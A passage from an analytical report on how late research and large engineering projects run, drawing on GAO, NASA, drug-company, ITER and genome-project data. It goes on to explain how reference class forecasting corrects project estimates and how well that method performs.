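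Small programs can overrun by much more in relative terms. Fersch (2012) found that a group of small defense programs planned to take 2.7 years on average and took 5.8, a ratio of 2.1. Most had planned for two or three years, but none finished in under four. The ratio is high partly because the plans were short, but the delays were also longer in absolute terms. These programs were about three years late, while the larger programs, which had planned for about six and a half years, were late by roughly two on average.

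*An Analysis of Weapon System Acquisition Schedules* (Drezner and Smith, 1990) found no strong association between a program's planned length and how well it kept to schedule. A study by CSIS, a Washington research institute, found less schedule growth in programs that began with realistic estimates. These findings are compatible because two years may be realistic for a simple radio, while ten may be too short for a new bomber. CSIS also found smaller overruns among programs that began under strong central oversight, which it says can curb the armed services' tendency to "sell" programs with optimistic schedules.

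### Twelve years to deliver a weapon

More recent figures come from the *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress. The report covers 75 major defense programs. The 43 that had reached initial operational capability took an average of 132 months (11 years) to do so. Another 17 that had not reached it expected to take 149 months (a little over 12 years).

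The 12 years is the total time from program start to delivery, not the delay. We cannot tell from the averages how late the programs are unless we also know their original schedules.

The 12-year average will probably rise. It leaves out six programs that have yet to set new delivery dates, most of them because of extensive delays. Eight others postponed important tests or reviews during the year without delaying delivery by a similar amount, leaving less time for the remaining work. The first Columbia-class submarine's planned operational date has slipped by only six months, but the program expects the shipbuilder to deliver it at least 18 months late.

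The average development time for finished programs excludes cancelled ones. OCX, a new ground control system for the GPS satellites, had been in development for more than 13 years and had cost over $7 billion when the Air Force's acquisition executive recommended cancelling it in late 2025. It had already run longer than the average finished program without delivering a usable system. As of March 2026, the Defense Department had not decided whether to cancel it. GAO had found in 2019 that the program was not acting on user feedback, which left a growing list of unresolved problems.

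The Army canceled its M-10 Booker combat vehicle after more than seven years, and the Navy cut its Constellation frigate program from 20 ships to two after years of design instability.

### Starting with unproven technology

Engineers rate how well proven a technology is on a nine-point scale of technology readiness levels. GAO generally treats a technology as mature at level 7, when a prototype has worked in realistic conditions. For satellites it accepts level 6, because testing in space is difficult.

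The Defense Department's middle tier of acquisition is a faster route for systems it can prototype or field within five years. Between 2018 and 2025, 18 of 40 programs entered it with immature technologies, some at technology readiness level 3 or 4. Two of those 18, both for hypersonic missiles, have postponed their move to the next stage by at least a year. By contrast, the F-15EX fighter entered with its critical technologies at level 7 or higher and reached full-rate production within five years.

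The comparison is suggestive but doesn't show how much delay each missing level adds. The F-15EX is a new version of an aircraft that has flown since the 1970s, so it would probably have been quicker to develop regardless of its readiness scores. Planners can also overlook critical technologies. Eleven programs entered the fast route without identifying any. The Army's XM30 combat vehicle program identified its critical technologies only seven years after joining that route, and then found that several were immature.

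Stronger evidence links schedule growth to how well developers understand a program's design. GAO's 2020 assessment compared programs that followed certain practices with programs that did not. Two of the practices were releasing at least 90 percent of the design drawings and testing a complete prototype by the critical design review, which checks whether a design is stable enough to build. Across three such practices, schedule growth was 10 to 13 percent for programs that followed them and 43 to 50 percent for those that did not. Some of this gap may exist because teams can finish drawings and prototypes sooner when a system is easy to build.

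GAO recommends developing immature technologies separately and delivering a basic version of the system without them. This would help an aircraft program with one troublesome sensor, but not a research project whose only purpose is to make an unproven idea work.

### NASA's baselines

GAO's *NASA* (2026), a review of NASA's largest projects, reports that only two of the 18 projects in development slipped during the year, each by a month. The 18 projects' cumulative delay was 14 years, and three projects accounted for about 9.5 years of it: the Orion crew capsule, the radar satellite NISAR and the Low Boom Flight Demonstrator, an experimental supersonic aircraft.

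All three have now flown and will leave the portfolio, so the cumulative delay will fall by 9.5 years unless other projects slip, even though none of the remaining projects will have become faster. Similarly, this year's total grew by 11 months because two projects that had finished early dropped out of the count, even though the projects made up a month of delay overall.

The supersonic aircraft's delay depends on the schedule used for comparison. It first flew in October 2025, one month later than NASA had expected a year earlier, 12 months later than its revised baseline, and 45 months later than its original baseline.

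The table gives each project's overrun ratio, measured from the month NASA set the original baseline.

| Project | Baseline set | Planned first flight or launch | Actual date | Planned months | Actual months | Overrun ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low Boom Flight Demonstrator | Nov 2018 | Jan 2022 | Oct 2025 | 38 | 83 | 2.2 |
| NISAR | Aug 2016 | Sep 2022 | Jul 2025 | 73 | 107 | 1.5 |
| Orion, first flight with a crew | Sep 2015 | Apr 2023 | Apr 2026 | 91 | 127 | 1.4 |

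Some defense and space projects run unusually late, but IMAP, a NASA probe that studies particles from the Sun and interstellar space, launched in September 2025, three months before its baseline date. NASA's baselines include spare time for unexpected problems, which makes them easier to meet than a plan that assumes everything will go well.

Some delays begin outside the project. The satellite NISAR launched in 2025, three months later than planned, because an Indian rocket had failed on another mission and engineers had to check that NISAR's rocket did not have the same fault. When staff shortages helped delay the asteroid mission Psyche by a year, NASA also postponed a mission to Venus by at least three years.

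NASA sets its project baselines late. Senior officials approve a cost and a launch date at a review called key decision point C, after the team has developed the technology and completed a preliminary design in a phase called formulation. Delays before this review do not count as overruns.

Seventeen of NASA's 36 major projects were still in formulation and had no baseline, including the spacesuit for the Artemis missions to the Moon. In 2025 a review board criticised the spacesuit project's aggressive schedule and found that the contractor, Axiom, was behind on its work. The project still has no official delay because NASA has postponed the review that would set its baseline.

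NASA's overrun figures leave out the phase most like research. Orion's ratio of 1.4 shows how far a project can slip after its technology development should be complete. It is a poor guide to a date a team proposes before knowing whether the technology will work.

### Webb and Roman

NASA announced launch dates for the James Webb Space Telescope long before it set a formal baseline, so the project also shows how the schedule slipped in that earlier phase. In 1997, NASA planned to launch the telescope in 2007. By the time it set the baseline in 2009, the launch date was June 2014. A new plan in 2011 moved the launch to October 2018. NASA later postponed it again, and the telescope launched on December 25, 2021.

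Webb launched seven and a half years later than the 2009 baseline and about 14 years later than the 1997 plan, so measuring from the official baseline leaves out nearly half the delay. The ratios of actual to planned time, measured from the date of each plan, are much closer, at about 2.5 for the 1997 plan and 2.4 for the 2009 baseline. The ratio was still about 1.4 for the 2011 plan, which NASA made after years of experience with the project. Webb is a notorious case, and its ratios should not be taken as typical of space telescopes.

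NASA's next large observatory, the Nancy Grace Roman Space Telescope, may do better than Webb. According to GAO, the project had no new delays over the past year and saved $1 million. In January 2026 it also reported a lower estimate of its development cost, which NASA had not finalized. Problems could still appear late in the project, as they did with Webb, which was still running into technical problems in 2018, shortly before its last stages of assembly and testing.

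## Late delivery in industrial and scientific research

NASA's overrun figures leave out the early phase that is most like research, but some industrial laboratories recorded how long they expected each project to take when it began and how long it actually took. Researchers have obtained few of these records, and most are more than fifty years old.

### Two drug companies

In the 1960s the economist Edwin Mansfield and his students obtained detailed records from two American drug companies. One made ethical drugs (mainly prescription medicines) and the other made proprietary drugs (sold over the counter). *Overruns and Errors in Estimating Development Cost, Time, and Outcome* (Mansfield, Rapoport and colleagues, 1971) presented the analysis, and *Estimating Social and Private Returns from Innovations* (Mansfield, 1996) summarised it.

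Projects at the prescription-drug company took an average of 1.61 times as long as estimated, and more than 80 percent exceeded their estimates. At the other company, the average was 2.95 times. *How Common Is Cost Overrun and Cost Growth?*, an appendix to a book on project costs, is the source of the sample sizes and the cost and time overruns for each type of project. It dates the projects to between 1950 and 1967.

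| Type of project | Projects | Actual ÷ estimated time | Actual ÷ estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prescription-drug company** | 75 | 1.61 | 1.78 |
| New dosage forms of existing drugs | 29 | 1.33 | 1.51 |
| Compounded products | 29 | 1.60 | 1.70 |
| New chemical entities | 17 | 1.89 | 2.25 |
| **Over-the-counter company** | 69 | 2.95 | 2.11 |
| Product improvements | 33 | 2.64 | 1.41 |
| New products | 36 | 3.24 | 2.75 |

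The figures contain small inconsistencies. For the second company, the appendix lists 69 projects in its table but 49 in its text. The correct number is probably 69, because the averages for the two project types then combine to 2.95. For the first company, the averages for the three types combine to 1.56 instead of 1.61, so at least one of those numbers is slightly off.

More novel projects had higher overrun ratios at both companies. A new chemical entity, meaning a drug with a new active molecule, ran later than a new dosage form, such as a syrup version of a tablet. But the company mattered more than the project's novelty. Projects to improve existing products at the second company overran by more, relative to their estimates, than projects to develop entirely new drugs at the first. Applying one of these ratios to another laboratory therefore assumes that the laboratory makes estimates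 the way that company did.

Projects with short estimates had proportionally larger time overruns at both companies. As with the small defense programs, this is partly because the same delay is a larger share of a short plan, so it doesn't mean that long projects have shorter delays.

Comparing cost overruns with time overruns hints at what caused the delays. Product improvements at the second company took 2.64 times as long as planned but cost only 1.41 times as much, so the company was spending on them at roughly half the planned monthly rate. Much of the delay probably came from waiting or from staff working on something else. For new chemical entities at the first company, cost grew more than time did, so those projects seem to have been late because they needed more work.

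### Projects that failed

It is unclear whether these averages include abandoned projects, which matters because failure was common. When staff at the over-the-counter company proposed a project, they estimated its chance of meeting its technical objectives. These estimates averaged 81 percent over 79 projects, and 76 percent of the projects succeeded.

The estimates were good on average but of little use for predicting which projects would fail. Mansfield reports that predictions based on them were wrong about 30 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent by chance. Predicting success every time would have been wrong in only 24 percent of cases. Staff were too pessimistic about projects that attempted small technical advances and too optimistic about those that attempted medium or large ones.

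Failed projects may overrun by more than successful ones. *Characteristics and Implications of Forecasting Errors in the Selection of R&D Projects* (Meadows and Marquis, 1968) compared initial forecasts with outcomes for 144 projects from five industrial laboratories. In all three laboratories with the necessary data, projects that failed technically or commercially exceeded their budgets by more than projects that became successful products.

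Suppose a laboratory finishes eight of ten projects in an average of 1.5 times their estimated duration and abandons the other two after 2.5 times theirs. Including the abandoned projects raises the average ratio from 1.5 to 1.7, which is still too low as a forecast of when all ten would deliver, since two never did. If a laboratory instead cancels failing projects early, counting them as finished on the day they stop would make its estimates look better than they were. Meadows and Marquis measured only cost, so their data cannot show which effect is larger for time.

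They think the forecasts were poor because a forecast influences the project it describes. Managers assign people and money according to the forecast, compare it with the progress they think they see, then revise both the forecast and the allocation. Reports reach managers late and are often deliberately biased. They write that most research managers have seen a project's expected and actual costs repeatedly overtake each other while the technical solution always seemed close. The laboratories typically spent more than half of their development budgets on projects that never became successful products.

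Cost overruns also varied with who proposed the project. At one chemical laboratory, projects that customers asked for cost about 1.3 times their estimates, compared with 2.2 times for projects that the laboratory's own staff proposed. Meadows and Marquis think this is because customers mostly wanted changes to existing products, while the staff suggested harder problems. The staff may also have been more attached to their own proposals, and the data cannot separate the two explanations.

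Forecasts covering shorter periods were more accurate. In the laboratory that forecast total project cost most accurately, the initial estimates accounted for 25 percent of the variation in actual costs. Another laboratory forecast only one year's spending at a time, and its estimates accounted for 57 to 74 percent. The laboratories belonged to different companies, but the result fits the common-sense view that a research group knows more about its next year than about when it will finish.

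### Other industrial samples

Swedish engineering firms had somewhat smaller delays than the drug companies. A 1990 study summarised in *How Common Is Cost Overrun and Cost Growth?* found average time ratios of 1.6 for 15 development projects at one company, 1.4 for 20 at another, and 1.6 for 91 in a survey of 54 companies. The average cost overrun was 120 percent at the first company and 30 percent at the second, even though their delays were similar.

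The Swedish study stressed three causes of delay. The most important was that companies raised their ambitions during the work and added functions to the product. The others were uncertainty and the loss of staff or money to competing products.

British work from the same period as the drug study adds less about duration. Allen and Norris studied 84 small research and development projects that took about 28 months each, and found no single factor that explained the cost overruns across all of them. The appendix suggests that small projects are easily disrupted by company politics, payment terms and changes in research priorities. Thomas (1971), in *Some Evidence on the Accuracy of Forecasts for R & D Projects*, noted that there was little evidence, but that it suggested cost estimates were extremely inaccurate. Later the same year, in *The Debiasing of Forecasts in Research and Development*,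 he tried using past bias to correct forecasts of costs, sales and prices for ten industrial projects.

Better scheduling may help a little. Meadows and Marquis cite a 1967 study of 37 government-sponsored development projects, 20 of which used PERT, a method for scheduling tasks that depend on one another. Forty percent of the projects using PERT overran, compared with 71 percent of the others. With so few projects, the difference could be due to chance, and well-run laboratories may have been the first to adopt PERT.

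The drug and Swedish ratios together come from about 270 projects. Mansfield wrote in 1996 that his data from the 1960s and 1970s seemed to be all that was available. He asked a small sample of research executives whether things had changed since then, and they thought not much had. Many believed forecasts had become worse because companies had cut the staff who made them. These are only impressions, and they are now thirty years old.

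### Clinical trials, doctorates and grants

Clinical trials are easier to check because they have public targets. A trial has to recruit a set number of patients, and it runs late if recruitment is too slow. In *What influences recruitment to randomised controlled trials?* (2006), Alison McDonald and colleagues reviewed 114 trials supported by two British public funders. Fewer than a third of the trials reached their original recruitment target, and about half received an extension.

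A later review by Stephen Walters and colleagues (2017) covered 151 trials from one of those funders, the Health Technology Assessment programme, and found that 56 percent reached their final recruitment target. The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because a trial's final target can be lower than its original one. Neither percentage measures the length of the delay, but both show that a study with a standard method and a protocol that lists every step can still miss its target because it depends on other people to take part.

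Doctoral research is closer to open-ended work, and many students never finish. The Council of Graduate Schools, an association of North American universities, found in *Ph.D. Completion and Attrition* (2008) that about 57 percent of the doctoral students it tracked had completed their degrees within ten years. American programmes commonly plan on five or six years. The P50 for all entrants is therefore under ten years, but there may be no P80, because fewer than 80 percent may ever finish, as with Kahneman's curriculum teams.

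These students did not each give a forecast, so the outcome can only be compared with the institution's plan of five or six years. Some students also left for good jobs, which is not a planning error.

Grant end dates are even worse evidence of late delivery. The US National Institutes of Health, for example, lets most grant holders extend the final year once, by up to 12 months, without prior approval. Counting extensions as delays would wrongly include researchers who have finished the proposed work and use the extra year to spend leftover money on something new. It would also miss those who let the grant end on time with the question unanswered and continue the work under their next grant.

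### ITER

ITER is an experimental fusion reactor that seven partners (China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States) are building in southern France. When they signed the agreement in 2006, they expected first plasma, a brief first run with hot ionised gas, in 2016. The reactor's main purpose is to fuse deuterium and tritium, the two forms of hydrogen that fuse most easily, at a later stage.

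| Date of plan | First operation with plasma | Deuterium–tritium operation |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | November 2019 | March 2027 |
| 2016 | December 2025 | 2035 |
| 2024 | 2034 | 2039 |

In 2006, the project's schedule put first plasma ten years away. The expected wait was about nine years in both 2010 and 2016, and about ten years again in 2024, although the project had built much of the machine by then. The expected wait for deuterium–tritium operation fell slightly, from about 17 years in 2010 to about 15 in 2024.

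If ITER meets its 2024 plan, first operation will have taken 28 years from 2006 instead of the planned 10, a ratio of 2.8. However, the 2016 and 2034 dates mark different milestones. The earlier plans called for a short test of a partly assembled machine, after which engineers would install more components. Under the 2024 plan, engineers will install those components first and operation will begin with a proper research programme, so the 2034 milestone is more useful than the one planned for 2016. The definition of deuterium–tritium operation has changed less, and its ratio, measured from the 2010 plan, would be about 1.7. Either ratio will rise if the dates slip again.

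Much of ITER's delay has come from building and fitting together parts that no factory had made before. In 2022, for instance, ITER announced that sections of the vacuum vessel had the wrong dimensions at their joints and that cooling pipes on the thermal shields had cracked. Workers had to remove a section they had already installed. These engineering problems have held up the experiment before it could address the scientific question of how a burning plasma behaves at this scale.

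### Research that met its date

The Human Genome Project finished early. It began in October 1990 with a plan to sequence human DNA in 15 years, and the partners announced that they had finished in April 2003, after twelve and a half years, or 0.83 times the planned duration. They also beat the revised target of the end of 2003, which they had set in 1998, the same year that a new company, Celera, set out to sequence the genome first.

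The Human Genome Project's "finished" sequence covered about 99 percent of the part of the genome that contains genes. Roughly 8 percent of the whole genome was still missing, mostly long repetitive stretches that the methods of the time could not read. Another group published the missing sequence, except for the Y chromosome, in 2022. Measured to that date, the work took 31 and a half years against a planned 15, a ratio of 2.1. The earlier endpoint is fairer to the project, since biologists had most of what they wanted by then, but the difference shows how much a ratio can depend on what is left out.

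Two projects in mathematics also have a reputation for going well. One is Flyspeck, Thomas Hales's project to formally prove the Kepler conjecture, which says that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the pyramid grocers use to stack oranges. In a formal proof, a computer program checks every logical step. Hales had published a conventional proof, but the referees could not fully certify it. He launched Flyspeck in 2003, estimated that it might need 20 work-years, and announced its completion in August 2014.

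Hales estimated 20 years of labor, and the project took 11 and a half calendar years. People sometimes compare these figures directly, but more than twenty people contributed, so the calendar time alone is not enough to tell whether the project took less work than Hales expected.

The Liquid Tensor Experiment has no overrun ratio because nobody set a completion date. In December 2020 the mathematician Peter Scholze challenged others to formalise his theorem with Dustin Clausen because he was not completely sure of one part of the proof. A team led by Johan Commelin verified that part within six months and the whole theorem by July 2022. Scholze was surprised at how quickly they did it.

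All three projects started with an existing method. Biologists had been sequencing DNA since the 1970s and needed to make it much cheaper, while both mathematical teams had a written proof to follow. *How Common Is Cost Overrun and Cost Growth?* distinguishes implementation projects, which need only existing knowledge, from development projects, which must produce new knowledge before they can finish. By this distinction, the three projects lean towards implementation, even though their results were new to science.

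The work was also split into pieces that people could do without waiting for the others. A laboratory sequencing one chromosome did not have to wait for another laboratory to finish its own, and a mathematician could use a lemma in a formal proof before a colleague had proved it. Splitting the work is not enough by itself, because ITER's work is split too, but its engineers cannot close the vacuum vessel until every section arrives and fits. This is the merge delay of parallel tasks on a very large scale.

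Three well-known successes can't show how often such projects succeed. People remember them partly because they went well, and nobody would list a formalisation that was quietly abandoned after two years. The three successes do make it plausible that a research project can finish on time when its method is known and its parts don't delay each other. The drug companies' new dosage forms, which had the lowest ratio of any group in that study, also support this.

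The table brings the ratios together with the endpoint each one uses.

| Type of research | Overrun ratio | What "finished" meant |
|---|---|---|
| Prescription drugs, 75 projects, 1950–67 | 1.61 (1.89 for new chemical entities) | End of the company's development project; treatment of cancelled projects unclear |
| Over-the-counter drugs, 69 projects, 1950–67 | 2.95 (3.24 for new products) | As above |
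| Swedish engineering, survey of 91 projects, 1990 | 1.6 | End of product development, often with added functions |
| British clinical trials | No ratio; about half extended in the 2006 review | Recruiting the target number of patients |
| North American doctorates | No ratio; 57% complete within ten years | Award of the degree |
| ITER, first operation, from 2006 | 2.8 if it meets the 2024 plan | Start of research with a more complete machine than first planned |
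| ITER, deuterium–tritium operation, from 2010 | About 1.7 if it meets the 2024 plan | Start of operation with fusion fuel |
| Human Genome Project | 0.83 | About 99% of the gene-containing part of the genome |
| Flyspeck | No ratio; estimate in work-years | A computer-checked proof of the whole theorem |
| Liquid Tensor Experiment | No ratio; no target date | A computer-checked proof of the whole theorem |

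## How reference class forecasting works and how well it performs

Reference class forecasting corrects a project's estimate using the distribution of overrun ratios in a class of similar finished projects. A company can calculate these ratios from its own records of how late its projects ran. Flyvbjerg turned Kahneman and Tversky's advice to take the outside view into a procedure that governments could follow. He developed it for large construction projects, so most of the evidence about it concerns costs.

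### Overruns on very large projects

Flyvbjerg's *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why* (2014) reports that nine out of ten megaprojects, which typically cost at least a billion dollars, go over budget. The Sydney Opera House cost 15 times its estimate. Flyvbjerg and Dan Gardner's *How Big Things Get Done* (2023) reports that only 8.5 percent of the projects in a database of more than 16,000 met both their budget and their schedule.

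That combined figure hides large differences between cost and time. The table's cost overruns for roads, bridges, tunnels and railways come from *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013), which measures them from the decision to build and excludes inflation. The nuclear figure comes from *Should we build more large dams?* (2014). The dam figures and the comparisons of delays come from the *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project* (2019), written for an investigation into a Canadian dam.

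| Type of project | Average cost overrun | Average schedule overrun |
|---|---|---|
| Roads | 20% | Lower than for dams |
| Bridges and tunnels | 34% | Bridges similar to dams, tunnels lower |
| Rail | 45% | Similar to dams |
| Hydroelectric dams | 96% | 42% |
| Nuclear power plants | 207% | Higher than for dams |

Dams and railways have similar delays, although the average cost overrun is twice as large for dams. The median dam goes 32 percent over budget and 27 percent over schedule. The average cost overrun and average delay for dams are much further apart because a few dams have very large cost overruns, while the worst delays are less extreme. Using the average cost overrun to correct a five-year dam schedule would give a forecast of nearly ten years, when the average delay implies about seven.

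### From past ratios to a forecast

Suppose a laboratory estimates that a new project will take 20 months. To correct the estimate, it would go through these steps:

1. Choose a class of similar finished projects.
2. Divide each project's actual duration by its estimated duration, using estimates made at the same stage as the new one.
3. Put the ratios in order from lowest to highest.
4. Choose an acceptable chance of overrun.
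5. Find the ratio that leaves that share of past projects above it. The uplift is the percentage by which this ratio exceeds 1.
6. Multiply the new estimate by the ratio.

The laboratory finds ten similar projects, with overrun ratios of 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.5, 1.7, 2.0, 2.6 and 4.0. If it accepts a 50 percent chance of overrun, it uses the fifth ratio, 1.3, because half of the projects had higher ones. This gives an uplift of 30 percent and a P50 forecast of 26 months. If it accepts only a 20 percent chance, it uses the eighth ratio, 2.0, which gives an uplift of 100 percent and a P80 forecast of 40 months.

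In *From Nobel Prize to project management*, Flyvbjerg (2006) recommends the P50 for investors with many projects, because savings on some can offset overruns on others. But when the ratios are skewed toward large overruns, the savings will be too small to offset them, so these investors should use the average ratio instead. The ten ratios average 1.73, so ten projects estimated at 20 months each would take 346 project-months in total, while their P50 forecasts add up to only 260.

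Flyvbjerg traces the method's first practical use to 2004, when the engineering firm Ove Arup reviewed the business case for a tram line in Edinburgh. The promoter had estimated a base cost of £255 million and added £64 million for contingency and optimism, for a total of about £320 million. In the reference class of rail projects, half had gone over budget by more than 40 percent and a fifth by more than 57 percent. Increasing the base cost by these percentages gave a median estimate (P50) of £357 million and an 80th-percentile estimate (P80) of £400 million.

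Arup thought even these figures were probably too low. The uplifts were based on estimates made when governments decided to build, whereas the tram line was still at an earlier stage, with more left to go wrong. The city later built only part of the line and joined it to part of another, so the final cost can't be used to judge the forecast's accuracy.

### Moving the estimate toward the class average

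Kahneman and Tversky's own version gives the planner's estimate more weight when such estimates have been good predictors. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

corrected forecast = class average + r × (planner's estimate − class average)

Here r is the correlation between past estimates and outcomes. Suppose similar projects took 36 months on average and the planner estimates 20. If r is 0.5, the corrected forecast is 36 + 0.5 × (20 − 36), or 28 months. The forecast would be 36 months if past estimates were uncorrelated with outcomes (r = 0) and 20 months if they were perfectly correlated (r = 1).

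This formula works when past estimates were right on average, but it corrects too little when they were too low. Buehler's thesis students predicted 33.9 days on average and took 55.5, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual times. For a student who predicted 33.9 days, the formula gives 38.9, but such a student would be expected to take about 55.5.

The solution is to compare the new estimate with the average past estimate instead of the average outcome:

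corrected forecast = average outcome + b × (planner's estimate − average estimate)

Here b is the average number of extra months that past projects took for each extra month in their estimates. If the past estimates averaged 24 months and b is 0.5, the forecast for the 20-month project is 36 + 0.5 × (20 − 24), or 34 months.

Multiplying the planner's estimate by an overrun ratio of 36 ÷ 24, or 1.5, would give only 30 months, because it keeps the planner's judgment that the project is shorter than average, which the formula partly discounts.

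Flyvbjerg describes reference class forecasting as moving the forecaster's best guess toward the class average. A standard uplift moves the expected overrun toward the average, but not the duration. For example, with a ratio of 1.5, estimates of 20 and 40 months become 30 and 60, so the gap between them grows from 20 months to 30. The formula is better than the ratio when the class is large, but b is hard to estimate from a few projects, so a laboratory with ten past projects may have to use the ratio.

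### Tests against other methods

Batselier and Vanhoucke (2016), in *Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management*, compared the method with two common alternatives, Monte Carlo simulation and earned value management. Monte Carlo simulation simulates the project many times with randomly varied task durations and costs. Earned value management projects the final duration and cost from the progress and spending so far. Reference class forecasting gave the best forecasts of both time and cost.

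However, the test used data from only one construction project, according to *Reference class forecasting*, Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues' 2025 review of 61 articles. Batselier and Vanhoucke tried four reference classes, ranging from construction in general to office finishing work, and reference class forecasting beat the other methods only when the class was similar enough to the project. They also credited it with stable forecasts, but a forecast that nobody updates is bound to be stable. They reported the same ranking of methods in a later study of 23 construction projects.

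Servranckx, Vanhoucke and Aouam, in *Reference Class Forecasting to improve time and cost forecasts*, tested the method on 52 projects from several industries. They asked 76 project managers in Belgium and Italy which properties make projects similar, then matched projects on one to six of these properties. Matching on one property improved time forecasts by 2.2 percentage points, and matching on five improved them by 6.9 points. Cost forecasts improved less, by 1.1 and 3.8 points.

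Adding a sixth property made both kinds of forecast slightly less accurate. When Servranckx and colleagues included the spread of past errors in the uplift, the forecasts were less accurate than uncorrected ones, probably because the uplifts were too large. These preliminary results suggest that the method can help with schedules, though the gains may be modest.

Other studies in the review by Cantarelli and colleagues had mixed results. Among 420 Turkish public buildings, reference class forecasting gave the most accurate cost forecasts before the design stage, but simple regression did better afterward. A study of 110 Icelandic transport projects found no urgent need for the method because existing forecasts were already good. In a study of 57 dams financed by the World Bank, using it would have stopped some bad projects but also some good ones, with no overall economic benefit. A separate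 2017 review found no experimental, statistically validated research on the method outside engineering.

### Results after governments adopted it

Most of these tests applied the method to finished projects. Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, instead studied projects whose budgets included the correction from the start. Britain made the method mandatory for large public projects in 2003. Before that, a review for the Treasury found an average cost overrun of 38 percent in 50 projects. Park found an average of 5 percent in 39 large transport projects that Britain approved after 2003 and completed before 2019.

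The comparison probably exaggerates the improvement because the earlier group covered many kinds of public project, while 35 of the 39 later projects were roads. Road projects had an average overrun of only 20 percent in Flyvbjerg's data.

Britain's P50 uplift for roads was 15 percent. If roads had continued to cost 20.4 percent more than their original estimates, adding this uplift to every budget would have reduced the average overrun to 1.204 ÷ 1.15 − 1, or 4.7 percent. Park's average overrun for roads was also 4.7 percent. The match may be luck, but it suggests that the method made budgets more realistic without making roads cheaper to build.

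Park also compared the British projects with 68 large American transport projects whose planners had used Monte Carlo simulation. The British budgets were meant to have a 50 percent chance of being enough, and 24 of the 39 projects (62 percent) stayed within them. The American budgets were meant to have a 70 percent chance, but only 53 percent of the projects stayed within theirs. The British result is close to what accurate budgets would produce, since if each project had a 50 percent chance, at least 24 of 39 would stay within budget about one time in ten.

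To compare the sizes of the overruns, Park adjusted the British budgets to the 70 percent level. On average, British projects cost 5 percent less than their adjusted budgets, while American projects cost 8 percent more than budgeted. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference for roads alone could be.

Even in Britain, the original P50 budgets were not enough for the projects as a group. The median project cost 5 percent less than its budget, but the average project cost 5 percent more because a few had large overruns. Park's data also leave out cancelled projects and cost increases during planning. The data do not show how well the method corrects schedules, because Britain's transport department applied it only to costs.

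Themsen (2019), in *The processes of public megaproject cost estimation*, describes a project that went badly even though the organisation in charge had used reference class forecasting to set the budget. In 2009 the Danish Parliament granted 23.6 billion kroner to replace all the country's railway signals. In November 2015 the organisation admitted that the work was harder than expected, and its two top executives and the program's director soon resigned. Over the next two years the new managers announced that the project would spend its entire reserve of 4.3 billion kroner, finish at least nine years late and deliver less than planned.

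Themsen argues that the method cannot remove bias because estimates always depend on people with their own interests and assumptions. One bad outcome is weak evidence for this, and the nine-year delay is not a fair test because the organisation had used the method to estimate costs, not the schedule. The case does show that a project can have a corrected budget and still be extremely late.

### Choosing the class

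Any project belongs to many classes, and each may imply a different uplift. This is the reference class problem. The *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project* found that Canadian dams had significantly smaller delays than dams elsewhere, although their cost overruns were similar. A planner correcting the schedule for a new Canadian dam could reasonably use either the Canadian dams or all dams. The Canadian dams are more similar to the new project, but there are fewer of them, so their smaller delays are more likely to be due to luck.

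A planner who wants a low uplift could choose a reference class that gives one. Cantarelli and colleagues suggest studying how much the forecast varies when different managers choose the class. They also describe methods that give more weight to the most similar projects or combine the class with information about the new project. These methods look more accurate, but most of the studies supporting them cover only a few projects or a narrow range of projects.

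A simpler safeguard is to use several plausible classes and report all the results. If three classes gave P50 ratios of 1.3, 1.6 and 2.0, the laboratory's 20-month estimate would become 26, 32 or 40 months. A reader could then see how much the forecast depends on the choice of class.

If planners believe their project is less risky than its reference class, Flyvbjerg would allow a lower uplift only if they had evidence that they estimate significantly better than the people behind the past projects. The *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018) applies the same standard to risk assessments based on the inside view, which should either match the outside view or be supported by clear evidence for the difference. Nobody has yet built a fusion power plant, so planners of one have to draw their reference class from other projects of similar novelty and complexity.

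### Small classes

A small reference class makes high percentiles unreliable. If the laboratory's new project comes from the same population as the ten finished ones, its ratio is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 11 when all the ratios are sorted. It therefore has an 8 ÷ 11, or 73 percent, chance of staying within the eighth-lowest past ratio, instead of the intended 80 percent. In general, a new project has a k ÷ (n + 1) chance of staying within the kth-lowest of n past ratios.

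To have at least an 80 percent chance of finishing on time, the laboratory should use the ninth ratio, 2.6, and promise 52 months instead of 40. The highest of the ten ratios gives only a 91 percent chance, and a P95 needs at least 19 past projects. Britain's original classes contained 172 road projects, 46 rail projects and 34 bridges and tunnels, so this adjustment would have made little difference to their P80s. It matters much more to a small organisation. One chemical company that tried the method found it suited large, uniform groups of projects but not its small number of varied ones.

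### Spending the uplift

Flyvbjerg acknowledges that large reserves can encourage waste, because contractors tend to spend whatever money is available. He recommends tight contracts and incentives to control costs. A research team might similarly fill spare time with extra experiments. Its funder could ask the team to plan for the P50 of 26 months, and could grant the 14 additional months needed to reach the P80 only if something goes wrong.

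Teams do not always spend the extra money. More than half of Park's British projects stayed within their corrected budgets. Cantarelli and colleagues call for research that follows projects after an uplift to see how the extra money affects them.

They also doubt that many funders would accept the uplifts that the data show are needed. A rail project needs an uplift of 68 percent for a 90 percent chance of staying within budget, which raises a $1 billion budget to $1.68 billion. A compromise of 20 or 30 percent might weaken cost control and still be too small to prevent an overrun. For rail, it would leave the project with a less than even chance of staying within budget.

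Flyvbjerg and Gardner suggest reducing the largest risks in advance so that a project needs less of a reserve. This is sensible, but Cantarelli and colleagues point out that it gives no statistical basis for deciding how much to reduce the uplift.

### Correcting an estimate twice

Critics have called the method a "contingency on a contingency". For the Edinburgh tram, adding 57 percent to the base cost gives £400 million, but adding it to the promoter's £320 million estimate, which already included contingency, gives £502 million. The correct figure depends on whether the estimates in the reference class also included contingency. If they did not, the higher figure counts the same risks twice. If they did and the projects still went 57 percent over, forecasters should apply the uplift to an estimate that includes contingency.

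Like Jørgensen's project leaders, estimators can also cancel out an uplift they know about by lowering their estimates beforehand. The reference class will include these lower estimates and produce a larger uplift only after the projects finish, which may take years.

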